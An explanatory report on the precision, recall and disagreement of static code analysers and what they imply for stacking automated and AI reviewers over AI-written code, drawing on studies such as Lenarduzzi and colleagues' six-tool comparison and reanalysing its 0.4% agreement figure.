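# What false alarms and disagreement among static analysers imply for stacking automated reviewers over AI-written code

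## What are automated code checkers, and what does it mean to stack them?

An automated code checker is a program that examines other programs and reports possible faults in them. The most familiar kind is the static analyser, which searches source code or compiled code without running it. Software companies have used static analysers for decades to catch mistakes before a product ships. In the last few years they have added AI reviewers, which are language models that read a proposed code change and comment on problems in it. Each problem that a checker reports is called a finding. Findings from static analysers are also called warnings or alerts.

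Stacking checkers means running several of them on the same code. The checkers will disagree, so a team that stacks them also needs a rule for deciding which findings to act on. The right choice of checkers and rule depends on the mistakes each checker makes.

### How a static analyser finds a fault

These three lines of Python might come from a shop's website. Line 1 takes a name from a visitor's web request, line 2 pastes it into a database query, and line 3 runs the query.

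```
1  name = request.GET.get("name")
2  query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
3  cursor.execute(query)
```

The fault is an SQL injection, named after the database language SQL. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name changes what the query does, and may be able to read other customers' orders.

A developer could look for such faults with a plain text search. *CodeQL zero to hero part 1* (2023), GitHub's tutorial on its own analyser, CodeQL, explains that this works badly because a search for "request" also hits comments and the names of harmless functions. Early analysers such as Flawfinder split the code into its words and symbols, discarded the comments, and compared function names with a list of dangerous ones. A tool of that type flags line 3, but it also flags every other database call in the shop's code, safe or not.

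Later tools parse the code into an abstract syntax tree, in which a function call is a node with its arguments beneath it, and match patterns in that tree. A rule can match calls to `execute` whose argument is anything other than a fixed piece of text. Line 3 still matches because `query` is a variable, while a call with the whole query written out no longer does. But a variable may hold safe text, and the rule does not track where that text came from.

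To find that out, the analyser has to follow data through the program from a source, where untrusted data enters (line 1), to a sink, the dangerous function (line 3). Simple data-flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, so it stops at line 2, where joining `name` to other text makes a new string. Taint tracking also follows values made from the original. It marks `name` as tainted, passes the mark on to `query`, and gives a warning when a tainted value reaches `execute`. In a program with branches, the analyser does this along a control flow graph, a map of the orders in which statements can run.

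Now suppose the shop's developers add a line that passes `name` through their own function, `clean`, which makes any input harmless. Analysers have a list of standard functions that do this, and they stop tracking an input once it passes through one. As GitHub acknowledges, a home-made function is not on the list, so the warning stays, and it is now a false alarm. The developers can add `clean` to the list, but if `clean` turns out to have a flaw, the analyser will then miss a real fault.

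### Why every analyser makes errors

Better engineering can reduce both kinds of error but cannot eliminate them. In their lecture notes *Static Program Analysis*, Møller and Schwartzbach trace this limit to results by Alan Turing and Henry Rice, which show that all interesting questions about how programs behave are undecidable. This means that no procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program.

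A perfect analyser would always finish, find every injection and never warn without cause. Suppose the shop's three lines are added to the end of a program that makes no database calls. The injection can then happen only if the original program finishes and execution reaches those lines. The perfect analyser's verdict would therefore reveal whether the original program finishes, but Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in all cases. So an analyser that always finishes can be complete (it misses no fault of the kind it looks for) or free of false alarms, but it cannot be both on all programs.

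In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues describe how designers must balance the errors a tool misses, the computing it needs, and the time its users spend, much of it on spurious warnings. They expected tools that guarantee to miss nothing to be used mainly where a single missed bug could be catastrophic. The analyser Semgrep makes no such guarantee, and its *Dataflow analysis engine overview* says users should "expect both false positives and false negatives". Semgrep treats every potential path through the code as possible, even paths that can never run, which produces false alarms. It also does not follow data through arrays and pointers in complicated cases, which produces misses.

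The literature uses "sound" and "complete" in opposite ways. Xie and colleagues call a tool sound when it detects every error of a certain class. Coding guidance from the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) calls such a tool complete, and calls a tool sound when it raises no false alarms.

Most everyday errors have simpler causes than undecidability. Cui, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of False Negatives and Positives of Static Code Analyzers*, examined 350 errors that the developers of three Java analysers, PMD, SpotBugs and SonarQube, had confirmed and fixed. Of these, 270 were false alarms and 80 were missed faults, but the ratio is a poor guide to how common each is, because users notice a wrong warning more easily than a missing one. The rule's writers had left out some case in 36% of the errors, and the tool did not handle a language feature or a library in another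 29%. One PMD rule warned about the condition `a > 8` but missed `a > 3 + 5`. Another recognised the constant `42` but not `(42)`. An analyser's errors thus depend a good deal on which cases its developers thought of, so two tools with the same purpose can easily give different results.

They also often differ in purpose. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed 246 static analysers for security. Together the tools can detect 161 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard numbered list, but most concentrate on a few well-known types such as injection and memory errors.

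### Checkers that work differently

Runtime tools check a program as it runs. A sanitizer, for example, adds instructions to the program that report memory and arithmetic errors as they occur. Its findings are nearly always real, because the error has just happened, but it can only catch errors triggered by the inputs the program is run on. Fuzzers generate many inputs, but Hermann and colleagues point out that they can still miss a fault that only one particular input triggers.

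A bounded model checker unrolls every loop in a program a fixed number of times, translates the result into a logical formula, and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks a stated property. The answer covers all inputs, but only up to that number of iterations, so the checker misses any fault that first appears in a later one.

An AI reviewer uses a language model instead of a list of rules. The model reads the change, often with tools that let it search the rest of the code or run tests, and writes its comments in ordinary language. It can detect that a function's behaviour does not match its description, which is hard to express as a general-purpose rule. It may also give different comments when run twice on the same code, and a developer who doubts a finding has no rule to look up. Turing's result applies to AI reviewers too, as it does to any program.

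### Counting the errors

Suppose two checkers, A and B, examine 10,000 functions, of which 100 contain a fault. The counts are invented.

| | Only A flags | Only B flags | Both flag | Neither flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a fault | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound functions | 267 | 168 | 30 | 9,435 | 9,900 |

Recall is the share of real problems that a checker reports. A flags 60 of the 100 faulty functions, so its recall is 60%. Precision is the share of a checker's findings that are real. Of A's 357 findings, 60 are real, so its precision is 17%. The false positive rate is the share of sound items that a checker flags. A flags 297 of the 9,900 sound functions, so its false positive rate is 3%. B has a recall of 50%, a precision of 20% and a false positive rate of 2%.

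Overlap is the degree to which two checkers flag the same items. A common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of items that both flag divided by the number that at least one flags. In the table it is 60 out of 545, or 11%. Low overlap may mean that the checkers catch different faults, which is useful, or only that they raise different false alarms. Here the differences are mostly false alarms, since 435 of the 485 functions that only one checker flags are sound.

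A false positive rate of 3% sounds good, and yet about five out of six of A's findings are wrong. The reason is that sound functions outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so a small share of them swamps a large share of the faults. If *p* is the share of items with a fault, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

With A's *r* and *f* unchanged, precision would be 69% if one function in ten were faulty and 2% if one in a thousand were. At the table's rate of one in a hundred, A's false positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.6% for precision to reach even 50%. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* makes the same argument about systems that raise an alarm when someone breaks into a computer network, and concludes that the false alarm rate is what limits their performance.

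Vendors and engineers often use "false positive rate" to mean the share of findings that are wrong. Kapur's marketing page, *How SonarQube minimizes false positives in code analysis below 5%*, gives a rate of 3.2% for 2025. That rate is a share of the 137 million issues on which users gave feedback, so it describes precision (roughly 97%, if the users judged correctly and the reviewed issues were typical) and can't be compared with A's 3%.

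Whether a finding counts as real also depends on who decides. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, which describes a platform with 146 analysers as of January 2018, defines an "effective false positive" as a finding on which developers took no positive action. This definition counts a real fault as false if the developer did not understand it, but does not count a mistaken warning that prompted a useful tidying-up. Google required checks that appear during code review to stay under 10% by this measure. The choice of measure can make a large difference. In one week in May 2009, Google's engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from the Java analyser FindBugs. They filed bug reports for 44% of them and fixed 16%, and either figure could be reported as the tool's precision.

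### Rules for combining findings

Under the union rule, a team acts on a finding if any checker reports it. In the table, the team would look at 545 functions and miss 20 faults. Under a voting rule, the team acts on a finding only if a set number of checkers report it. If both A and B must agree, the team would look at 60 functions and miss 70 faults.

A filter is a later checker that removes findings of an earlier one. As in a vote that must be unanimous, a finding is kept only if both checkers agree on it. But the filter examines only what the earlier checker has flagged, so a slow or expensive checker can be used as one. A filter placed after A can remove some of the 297 false alarms but can't recover the 40 faults that A never reported.

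### Stacks already in use

The code-hosting site GitHub runs a stack by default on code from its own Copilot agent. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) lists the project's tests and style checker, CodeQL, a database of security advisories, a scan for leaked keys and tokens, and Copilot's AI reviewer. The agent tries to fix any problems they find before it requests review. This is close to a union rule, with an AI system acting on the findings. The security and quality tools have run in parallel since April, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent’s validation tools are now 20% faster* (2026). In June the company extended CodeQL and the checks on dependencies and secrets to agents from other firms, including Claude and OpenAI Codex. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) credits the checks with preventing hundreds of potential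 leaks and vulnerabilities since October 2025, but gives no count of false alarms.

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) provides the best evidence on how often AI reviews AI. A pull request is a proposed code change submitted for review before it joins the main code. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb searched public GitHub records from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for signatures of AI products, such as a standard line that an agent adds to its text or an account that only the vendor controls. They found 2,830,284 pull requests by AI agents, of which 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one identifiable AI review. The product that wrote the pull request reviewed 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed 45,269. Each count includes the 4,773 that had both kinds of review.

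The number of such pull requests grew from fewer than a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to more than 80,000 in the third. Copilot reviewed 96% of the AI-reviewed pull requests that it had written, while other companies' reviewers handled almost all of those written by Claude Code.

Having two AI reviewers on one change was still unusual. Going by the study's count of author–reviewer pairs, at most 1,990 pull requests besides the 4,773 had more than one outside reviewer. Fewer than 3% of the AI-reviewed changes therefore had two identifiable AI reviewers. These figures exclude static analysers and tests, which many of the changes probably also went through.

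The totals are lower bounds, because agents do not always leave a signature and vendors can remove it. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb also did not observe human review, so a person may have read many of these changes too. Two products may run on the same language model, which would make the second opinion less independent than the product names suggest. The study found that reviewers respond differently to different agents' code. The AI reviewer CodeRabbit labelled 35% of its comments on Claude Code's changes as suggestions to restructure working code, against 10.5% on Copilot's, though differences in the changes themselves may account for that. The data cannot show whether the comments were correct.

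The history of static analysis gives reason to doubt such stacks. Analysers are often wrong, and different analysers rarely report the same faults. If AI reviewers are similar, each added checker brings its own false alarms. These take up people's attention, and they can do more harm when an agent does the fixing. Kapur warns that an agent that "fixes" a nonexistent fault may introduce a real one. Any kind of fault that all the checkers miss stays in the code, yet a team is likely to feel safer when five checkers report nothing than when one does. By this argument, adding checkers may increase false alarms and false assurance faster than it increases protection.

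## How often are static analysers right, and how often do they agree?

In *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools*, Lenarduzzi, Pecorelli and colleagues measured how often six widely used tools are right and how often they agree. They ran SonarQube, PMD, FindBugs, Checkstyle, Coverity Scan and Better Code Hub on open-source Java programs from the 2013 release of the Qualitas Corpus, a research collection of 112 systems. Coverity Scan and Better Code Hub could not analyse all of them, which left 47 projects with 74,486 classes. Each tool has a separate rule for each kind of problem, and in these projects 936 rules produced 13,554,762 findings.

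Many of those findings are unrelated to bugs. Coverity Scan and FindBugs look mainly for coding errors, such as a file the program never closes. Checkstyle checks code against a style guide, and Better Code Hub checks it against ten guidelines such as "write short units of code". The study counts a finding as real if it correctly identifies a quality issue, however small.

### The precision of six tools

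Two of the researchers independently judged a sample of findings from each tool, reading the class around each finding. They then met for four hours to settle their disagreements. Their judgements before the meeting matched well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Tool | Findings judged | Real | Precision | All findings in the 47 projects |
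|---|---|---|---|---|
| SonarQube | 384 | 69 | 18% | 418,433 |
| Better Code Hub | 375 | 109 | 29% | 27,888 |
| Coverity Scan | 367 | 136 | 37% | 7,431 |
| PMD | 384 | 199 | 52% | 3,380,493 |
| FindBugs | 379 | 217 | 57% | 33,704 |
| Checkstyle | 384 | 330 | 86% | 9,686,813 |

With samples of this size, each precision figure has a margin of error of up to about five percentage points. Chance could explain the gap between PMD and FindBugs, but not the one between SonarQube and FindBugs.

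Lenarduzzi and colleagues blame the poor scores mostly on rules that are too sensitive, such as those with thresholds so low that harmless code exceeds them. PMD's false alarms were often about names. One of its rules requires the word "Abstract" in the name of every abstract class, but some projects' written guidelines prescribed something else. FindBugs often raised false alarms about casts, which tell a Java program to treat an object as a more specific type and which fail if the object is of another type. It warned about casts with no check in front of them, but in most of these cases the developers had already made sure elsewhere that the cast could not fail.

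Checkstyle scored 86% on a much easier task. Its most frequent rule concerns indentation, which a program can measure exactly. All the indentation findings in the sample were correct, but acting on them would make the code tidier without removing any defects. Indentation and tab characters account for 6.4 million findings, or 47% of everything the six tools reported, which distorts any pooled figure. If the sample results held for all findings, a team that ran all six tools under a union rule would have a precision of about 75%, compared with 48% without Checkstyle.

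The researchers ran every tool with its default settings and did not systematically examine which conventions each project followed. They consider their figures a lower bound because they may have marked findings as false that a project's own developers would have accepted. Checkstyle's figure could also be too high, because when a project uses tabs on purpose, the tool's reports about them are correct but the developers don't want them.

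It is also unclear which findings the samples represent. Lenarduzzi and colleagues report how many findings they drew each sample from, but this number matches the total for the 47 projects only for FindBugs. For SonarQube, they sampled from 62,293 findings, about a seventh of the total in the table.

They did not measure recall, because nobody has a complete list of the problems in these programs. FindBugs had a precision of 57%, but it could have caught most of the bugs or hardly any.

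### Has precision improved?

The study used old tools, including a 2017 version of Coverity Scan, on programs from 2013 or earlier, before Java gained some of its present features. Newer studies have measured the precision of other tools on other code, so they can't establish whether precision has changed over time.

The worst recent figures come from Tencent, the Chinese technology company. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), developers reviewed the company's static analysis warnings, and a second person rechecked each one they had called false. Of 433 warnings, 328 were false alarms, a precision of 24%. The false alarm rate rises above 90% when it includes the many others that the researchers had left out because the surrounding code was incomplete or inaccessible. The researchers explain that companies set up their analysers to miss as few bugs as possible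 and accept the resulting false alarms.

*An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (2026) reports a much lower rate of false alarms. The researchers reviewed 360 findings from several scanners and judged 22.2% to be false (95% confidence interval 17.6% to 27.6%). They had first cleaned the results with a set of rules, removed duplicates, and dropped findings that did not concern onboard software, and they suggest that this filtering partly explains the lower rate. The 22.2% therefore describes a filtered list, and one tool, Cppcheck, supplied over half of it.

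*Using machine learning approaches to classify false-positives generated by static analysis tools* (Deshapriya, Licorish and Woodford, 2026) reviews older data sets that show a similar spread. One contains 9,871 warnings from Samsung's in-house analyser, covering six types of fault, and about 10% are false alarms. It includes only warnings that developers had resolved or marked as false, so it omits those they ignored. Another contains 224,484 warnings from 160 SonarQube rules, and about 79% are false. The researchers who built it labelled the warnings using the code's later history.

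That puts SonarQube's precision at about 21%, close to the 18% in the six-tool study. Both are far below the roughly 97% implied by the vendor's 2025 figure. The product may have improved a great deal since, but the vendor also counted only issues on which users chose to give feedback. Lenarduzzi and colleagues sampled all kinds of findings, including many that a developer would never bother to give feedback on.

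None of this shows that analysers have improved in general. Deshapriya and colleagues still describe high rates of both false alarms and missed faults in the tools that did best in their earlier comparison. Precision seems to depend far more on which rules a team enables and what it filters out than on the year.

### What developers do with false alarms

Checking one warning at Tencent took 10 to 20 minutes. With 433 warnings for 105 real bugs, that is about 40 to 80 minutes of checking per bug. If 90% of the warnings are false, it rises to 100 to 200 minutes. That may still be worthwhile for a bug that would have brought down a payment system, but it is too long to spend on finding an unused variable.

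The Tencent figure is a useful comparison for the six-tool study, whose two inspectors spent about 160 hours on some 2,270 findings. That is roughly two minutes per judgement if the 160 hours is their combined time, or four if they each spent that long. They had not written the code, and they looked beyond the flagged class in only five cases. Some of their verdicts might have changed with more time.

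Developers often avoid noisy tools. In interviews that Johnson and colleagues published in 2013, developers named false positives and the way tools present their warnings as barriers to wider use. Lenarduzzi and colleagues compare their results with these interviews, and the precision figures suggest that developers have good reason to avoid the tools.

Lenarduzzi and colleagues cite research in which developers had resolved an average of 13% of the issues SonarQube reported, and other work showing that developers prioritise the rules with the highest severity. The unresolved issues were not necessarily false alarms, since developers also leave real problems alone when they are trivial or when changing working code is risky.

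Data sets that label warnings by usefulness show similar results. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) labels about 146,000 of roughly 1.08 million warnings (13.5%) from PMD and SpotBugs, the successor to FindBugs, as "actionable". That share may depend on how the researchers assembled the collection.

Google counts a report as an "effective false positive" if developers don't act on it, even when the report is correct. Checkstyle could do very badly by that standard if developers ignore its correct reports about indentation. The share of findings judged correct can be much higher than the share developers fix. Inspectors in the six-tool study judged 57% of FindBugs' findings to be real, while Google's engineers fixed only 16% of the FindBugs findings they reviewed in 2009.

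For a stack of checkers, the share of findings that developers act on is probably the more useful measure, because it reflects what the findings are worth to the people who read them. Its one serious weakness is that it counts real findings as false when developers have stopped reading a tool's output, so a good tool that nobody trusts can score as badly as a bad one.

### The 0.4% agreement figure

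Lenarduzzi and colleagues also report that the six tools agree very little, with an overall figure of about 0.4%. They define the agreement between two tools as

agreement = findings of the two tools in the same position / findings of the tool that reported fewer.

"The same position" can mean the same class, or overlapping lines within the same class. The counts in the study's tables do not fit this definition, under which 0.4% would mean that only about one finding in 250 had a counterpart from the other tool.

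One reason to doubt the class-level counts is that they are identical to the line-level counts for all ten pairs of tools that have both. (Coverity Scan has no line-level results because the researchers could not export its line numbers.) Two findings can be in the same class without touching the same line, so the class-level counts should be much larger. The description of the class-level table suggests that the researchers reused the line-level overlaps in it.

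The class-level figure for Checkstyle and PMD, 0.144%, is also not believable as a share of findings. Checkstyle reported about 130 findings per class and PMD about 45. If the figure were right, more than 99.8% of PMD's 3.4 million findings would be in classes where Checkstyle, which flags even bad indentation, found nothing.

Another part of the study contradicts the table. Checkstyle and PMD each have a rule about missing braces, and Lenarduzzi and colleagues report 100% agreement between the two rules, which means that every finding from one had a finding from the other in the same class. PMD's rule produced 110,241 findings and Checkstyle's produced 245,110. Whichever rule the 100% refers to, at least 110,241 findings must have had a counterpart, but the table gives 4,872 for all the rules of the two tools combined.

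The tables most likely count pairs of rules. The number 4,872 would then mean that 4,872 combinations of a Checkstyle rule and a PMD rule flagged the same lines at least once in the 47 projects. The text also uses the phrase "17,977 rule pairs" for the ten pairs of tools. In the earlier version that Lenarduzzi, Lujan and colleagues (2021) released under the same title, the tables with these numbers have the heading "Rule pairs". The later version changes the heading to "Issue pairs" and adds the formula above, but the numbers stay the same. No count is larger than the number of possible rule pairs.

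If so, the published percentages are a count of rule pairs divided by a count of findings, which has no clear meaning. It makes more sense to divide by the number of possible rule pairs. Checkstyle had 88 rules that produced findings and PMD had 275, which makes 24,200 possible pairs. The table compares the published percentages with the recalculated ones for some of the tools.

| Tools | Overlaps | Published share | Possible rule pairs | Share of possible rule pairs |
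|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkstyle and PMD | 4,872 | 0.144% | 24,200 | 20.1% |
| SonarQube and PMD | 4,126 | 0.98% | 49,500 | 8.3% |
| FindBugs and PMD | 3,161 | 9.4% | 70,125 | 4.5% |
| SonarQube and FindBugs | 849 | 2.5% | 45,900 | 1.8% |
| Better Code Hub and Checkstyle | 440 | 1.6% | 704 | 62.5% |
| All ten pairs of tools | 17,977 | 0.4% | 234,389 | 7.7% |

Lenarduzzi and colleagues name FindBugs and PMD as the pair that agrees most and Checkstyle and PMD as the pair that agrees least. But FindBugs and PMD rank first only because FindBugs reported so little, which makes the divisor small. The order changes completely when overlap is counted in rule pairs, with Checkstyle and PMD overlapping more than four times as much as FindBugs and PMD.

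The five rows for Coverity Scan, which exist only at class level, may give yet another kind of count. Their values range from 117 to 128, close to the 130 Coverity Scan rules that produced findings, so they look like counts of the rules that had at least one neighbour from the other tool.

One of the researchers checked 300 of the overlaps by hand and found no errors. This is good evidence that their program matched positions correctly, but it is still unclear what the program was counting.

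The 0.4% is therefore not evidence that the tools agree on one finding in 250, let alone one bug in 250. The recalculated 7.7% is not a rate of agreement either, because it gives a pair of rules that coincided once the same weight as a pair that coincided 100,000 times, and most pairs of rules were never meant to find the same thing. The study does support the conclusion that the tools have very different rules and report very different numbers of findings. How many of those findings coincide is still unknown, although it could be calculated from the original data.

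Analysers can flag the same place in the code without reporting the same problem. Lenarduzzi and colleagues examined 66 cases of 100% agreement at class level and found that only six concerned the same problem. All six matched a Checkstyle rule with a PMD rule, on matters such as missing comments, variable names and braces. One of the other 60 matched Better Code Hub's guideline "automate tests" with a Coverity Scan rule about a branch of code that can never run.

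Such matches are easy to get. That Coverity rule produced only one finding across all 47 projects, so it has 100% agreement with every rule that any other tool applied in the same class. The check shows that two tools can point at the same place for unrelated reasons. It doesn't measure how often two tools report the same bug when both are looking for it.

In *Should We Trust Automated Static Analysis Tools?*, Lujan (2020) concluded from 53 projects that SonarQube, Coverity Scan and Better Code Hub "hardly agree". This does not independently confirm the six-tool study, because Lujan also worked on that study and both used the same collection of programs.

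### Five tools looking for the same faults

An older and smaller study gives better evidence on agreement, because it compared tools on the same tasks. Rutar, Almazan and Foster (2004), in *A Comparison of Bug Finding Tools for Java*, chose five tools that use different techniques. PMD matches patterns in the code, while FindBugs and JLint also follow data through it. ESC/Java tries to prove that the program obeys certain rules, and Bandera uses model checking. Only the first four ran on the study's five real programs, because Bandera could not handle Java's standard library.

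The researchers begin with a 22-line example that contains several mistakes. PMD reported an unused variable. FindBugs reported that the code ignores how many bytes it has read, may leave a file open, and compares two pieces of text incorrectly. JLint also reported the faulty comparison. ESC/Java correctly reported that a loop runs past the end of an array, but its warning that an object might be missing was false. Together the four tools reported six different problems, and only the faulty comparison was reported by more than one tool.

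On the real programs, the tools differed enormously even in how much they reported.

| Type of warning | ESC/Java | FindBugs | JLint | PMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults between parallel threads | 126 | 122 | 8,883 | 0 |
| Use of an object that may be missing | 9,120 | 18 | 449 | 0 |
| Position outside an array | 1,810 | 0 | 264 | 0 |
| All warnings | 27,469 | 1,388 | 11,138 | 5,288 |

Some of the zeros mean only that a tool does not look for that fault. PMD, for example, has no check for missing objects or array positions. But where several tools did look for the same fault, Rutar and colleagues found little overlap in the places the tools reported.

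ESC/Java and FindBugs report such different numbers of warnings that their overlap cannot be high. Even if ESC/Java had also reported all 18 of FindBugs's warnings about missing objects, the Jaccard similarity of the two tools would be 18 out of 9,120, or 0.2%. This low figure alone does not show whether FindBugs adds anything.

Part of the difference comes from how the researchers set up the tools and counted the warnings. ESC/Java is designed for programmers to add notes to their code, for example that a certain value is never missing. Rutar and colleagues ran it without such notes, so it often warned about problems that notes could have ruled out. JLint sometimes reported the same possible deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever, several hundred times. The researchers counted every repetition because they wanted to measure how much output a developer would face.

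They also tested a weaker form of agreement. Two tools might report different lines but still give many warnings for the same classes, and so point developers to the same risky code. The correlation between the numbers of warnings per class was 0.33 for JLint and FindBugs, 0.31 for FindBugs and PMD, and 0.15 for JLint and PMD, where 1 is a perfect correlation. So the number of warnings one tool gives for a class is a poor predictor of the number another gives. JLint's repeated warnings may have lowered its correlations, but the correlation between FindBugs and PMD is also low.

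Rutar and colleagues did not measure precision, because there were far too many warnings to review. They read only several dozen. In three of these, FindBugs correctly reported double-checked locking, a well-known faulty way of setting up an object that several threads share. PMD missed all three, although it has a rule for the same mistake. Many of JLint's warnings about missing objects were false. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from real faults that only one tool finds and some from false alarms, but these examples are too few to show how much comes from each.

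The correct answers were known for only one part of the study. Bandera came with 16 example programs of 100 to 300 lines each, eight of which contained a deadlock. Bandera found all eight and raised no false alarms. ESC/Java gave deadlock warnings for those eight and for one program without a deadlock. JLint found problems in five of the eight. FindBugs and PMD gave no deadlock warnings.

Agreement was much higher here. Bandera and ESC/Java flagged nine programs between them and agreed on eight of them, a Jaccard similarity of 89%. The conditions were unusually favourable, since the programs were tiny, the fault was well defined, and the examples came from Bandera's own developers. The count was also per program, which hides how many separate warnings each tool gave. Still, the result shows that static analysers can overlap heavily, depending on the fault, the code, and how finely the researchers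 compare the findings.

Rutar and colleagues concluded that developers would always need several tools, and they built a program that combines the tools' output and ranks classes by number of warnings. One ranking scales each tool's warning counts before adding them, so that a tool that issues many warnings does not dominate the total. Another counts each type of warning only once per class. The main window of a file-sharing program was in the top ten of both rankings, but it ranked fourth for FindBugs alone, 13th for JLint and 30th for PMD. A developer using only JLint or PMD might never have reached it. The researchers did not establish whether the top-ranked classes had more bugs than the others, and they describe the test as preliminary.

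## What do analysers miss, and what does their disagreement show?

Two analysers can give different results on the same code because they look for different kinds of fault, report the same fault under different names or on different lines, or reach opposite verdicts on the same question. Jaccard similarity and other measures of overlap do not distinguish these three cases, which mean very different things for a team that runs several tools.

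### Three causes of low overlap

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Quality Assurance Tools for Java*, matched 1,813 rules from six tools to the categories of the CWE list. In Infer, an analyser from Facebook, 23% of the rules were in the category for pointer problems, such as using an object that may be missing (a "null pointer"). Semgrep had no rules in that category, but 26% of its rules were in the one that includes SQL injection. If Infer reports a missing object and Semgrep reports an injection in the same program, both can be right, and a team that ran only one tool would miss a fault. Such disagreement is a good reason to use several tools.

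Tools sometimes report the same bug under different names or at different lines, which mostly affects how researchers count. *On the Real-World Effectiveness of Static Bug Detectors* (Tomassi and Rubio-González, 2021) gives an example from OpenPnP, software for a machine that places electronic components. One function passes an image to a function in another file, but the image exists only if debugging is switched on, and the program crashes otherwise. Infer reported the line that passes the image, and SpotBugs reported a line in the other file that uses it. Both tools had found the bug, but a script that compares files and line numbers would count two unrelated findings. Different names can cause the same problem. For example, some tools treat freeing the same memory twice as a form of using memory after freeing it, while others list it separately.

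Opposite verdicts are more serious. These lines, slightly simplified, come from Traccar, a GPS tracking system:

```
1  if (channel == null) {
2      channel.write(response, remoteAddress);
3  }
```

The programmer reversed the test in line 1, so the program tries to write to the channel only when there is no channel. SpotBugs and two other tools reported the bug. Infer did not, although it looks for missing objects. Tomassi and Rubio-González suggest that Infer ignores the information in such tests. At least one tool must be wrong about the line, but the disagreement alone does not show which.

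Tools that check for the same defect often use different methods. Cui and colleagues explain that SonarQube checks for missing objects by symbolic execution, which follows the program's paths with symbols in place of actual values, while SpotBugs follows data through the compiled code. Small details in the code can also determine whether a tool reports an error. In the study by Rutar and colleagues, PMD missed the three locking errors that FindBugs reported, because other code, such as error handling, was mixed in with the pattern PMD looks for.

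The absence of a warning is weaker evidence than a warning, because many tools hide findings they rate as uncertain. Two runs of the same tool can therefore disagree if their confidence settings differ. In Tomassi and Rubio-González's study, SpotBugs found nine of the 102 bugs when set to include low-confidence warnings, and four when set to report only high-confidence ones.

More than one of these causes can be at work in one short file. In *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase*, Li, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for tools that engineers at the defence company BAE Systems could use without special training. They compared five analysers on a small C++ program that decodes text and contains several known bugs. The program can read and write outside its arrays, copies text into a 20-character space without checking the length, and never releases some of its memory.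 According to their documentation, all five analysers detect buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the space reserved for its data.

| Tool | Warnings | What the warnings concern |
|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck | 0 | – |
| Infer | 0 | – |
| ESBMC | 1 | The text to be copied may be missing |
| Clang | 3 | An unsafe copying function; two pieces of memory never released |
| IKOS | 17 | Mostly possible accesses outside an array, in the examples published |

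IKOS did not report the unreleased memory because it is not designed to check for it. ESBMC and Clang both warned about the copying step, but one warned that there may be nothing to copy and the other that the text may not fit. ESBMC flagged a line inside the copying function, while Clang flagged the line that calls it. Cppcheck and Infer reported none of the bugs, including the array errors they are supposed to detect, so they were wrong about those errors and IKOS was right. Li and colleagues do not say how many of IKOS's 17 warnings were correct. Across the whole codebase, the tools produced more than 160,000 findings, the vast majority from IKOS. About 40,000 of the findings were in library code that the engineers had not written.

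### How many real faults do analysers find?

Disagreement can only draw attention to faults that at least one tool reports. To measure what all the tools miss, researchers need a list of known faults. They usually take bugs that developers have fixed, run the tools on the version before the fix, and check whether any warning describes the bug.

In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?*, Habib and Pradel (2018) tested SpotBugs, Infer and Google's Error Prone on 594 bugs from 15 Java projects. Together, the tools found 4.5% of the bugs, or about 27. Habib and Pradel checked every possible match between a warning and a bug by hand. They describe the tools as mostly complementary, meaning that different tools found different bugs.

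Liu and colleagues ran six tools on 1,425 bugs from five collections. PMD did best with 10.2%, followed by SonarQube with 9.5%, Error Prone with 7.6% and SpotBugs with 6.0%. Infer found 1.3% and Semgrep 0.3%, partly because both concentrate on faults that were rare in these collections. The researchers say that the tools missed over 80% of the bugs. (Their count of 311 detected bugs would make it 78%.)

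Even these results overstate how many bugs the analysers found. The study counted a bug as found if a warning appeared in the faulty version and disappeared in the fixed one, but a warning can disappear by coincidence. In one case PMD had flagged unnecessary parentheses, and the developers happened to rewrite that code when they fixed the bug. Liu and colleagues read 50 of the warnings and judged that 37 were style or performance suggestions that gave little help in finding the bug. When they required the warning to be in the same CWE category as the bug, PMD's total fell from 146 bugs to 8, and SonarQube's from 136 to 12.

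In *To what extent could we detect field defects?*, Thung, Lucia and colleagues (2014) concluded that five tools could have detected many of 200 real defects in three Java programs, though the tools missed a substantial share. The way the researchers matched warnings to bugs also helps to explain this more favourable result. They compared the lines the tools flagged with the lines that contained the defects, and one tool, Checkstyle, reports so much that it will often flag a faulty line for an unrelated reason.

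Karampatsis and Sutton (2020), in *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?*, collected simple Java mistakes that developers had corrected by changing one statement, such as calling the wrong function. The analyser SpotBugs flagged the right line for about 12% of them, but with all its warnings switched on it also produced more than 200 million others. Any warning on the right line counted as a detection, even if it was about something else, so Karampatsis and Sutton say the true recall is even lower.

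Recall is higher when tools are designed for the fault in question, but it can still be poor. Tomassi and Rubio-González tested five tools on 102 real bugs in which a Java program crashes because an object is missing. All five look for this mistake, and three look for nothing else. Together the tools found 30 of the bugs (29%) and gave 567,377 warnings about missing objects across the faulty and fixed versions of the programs.

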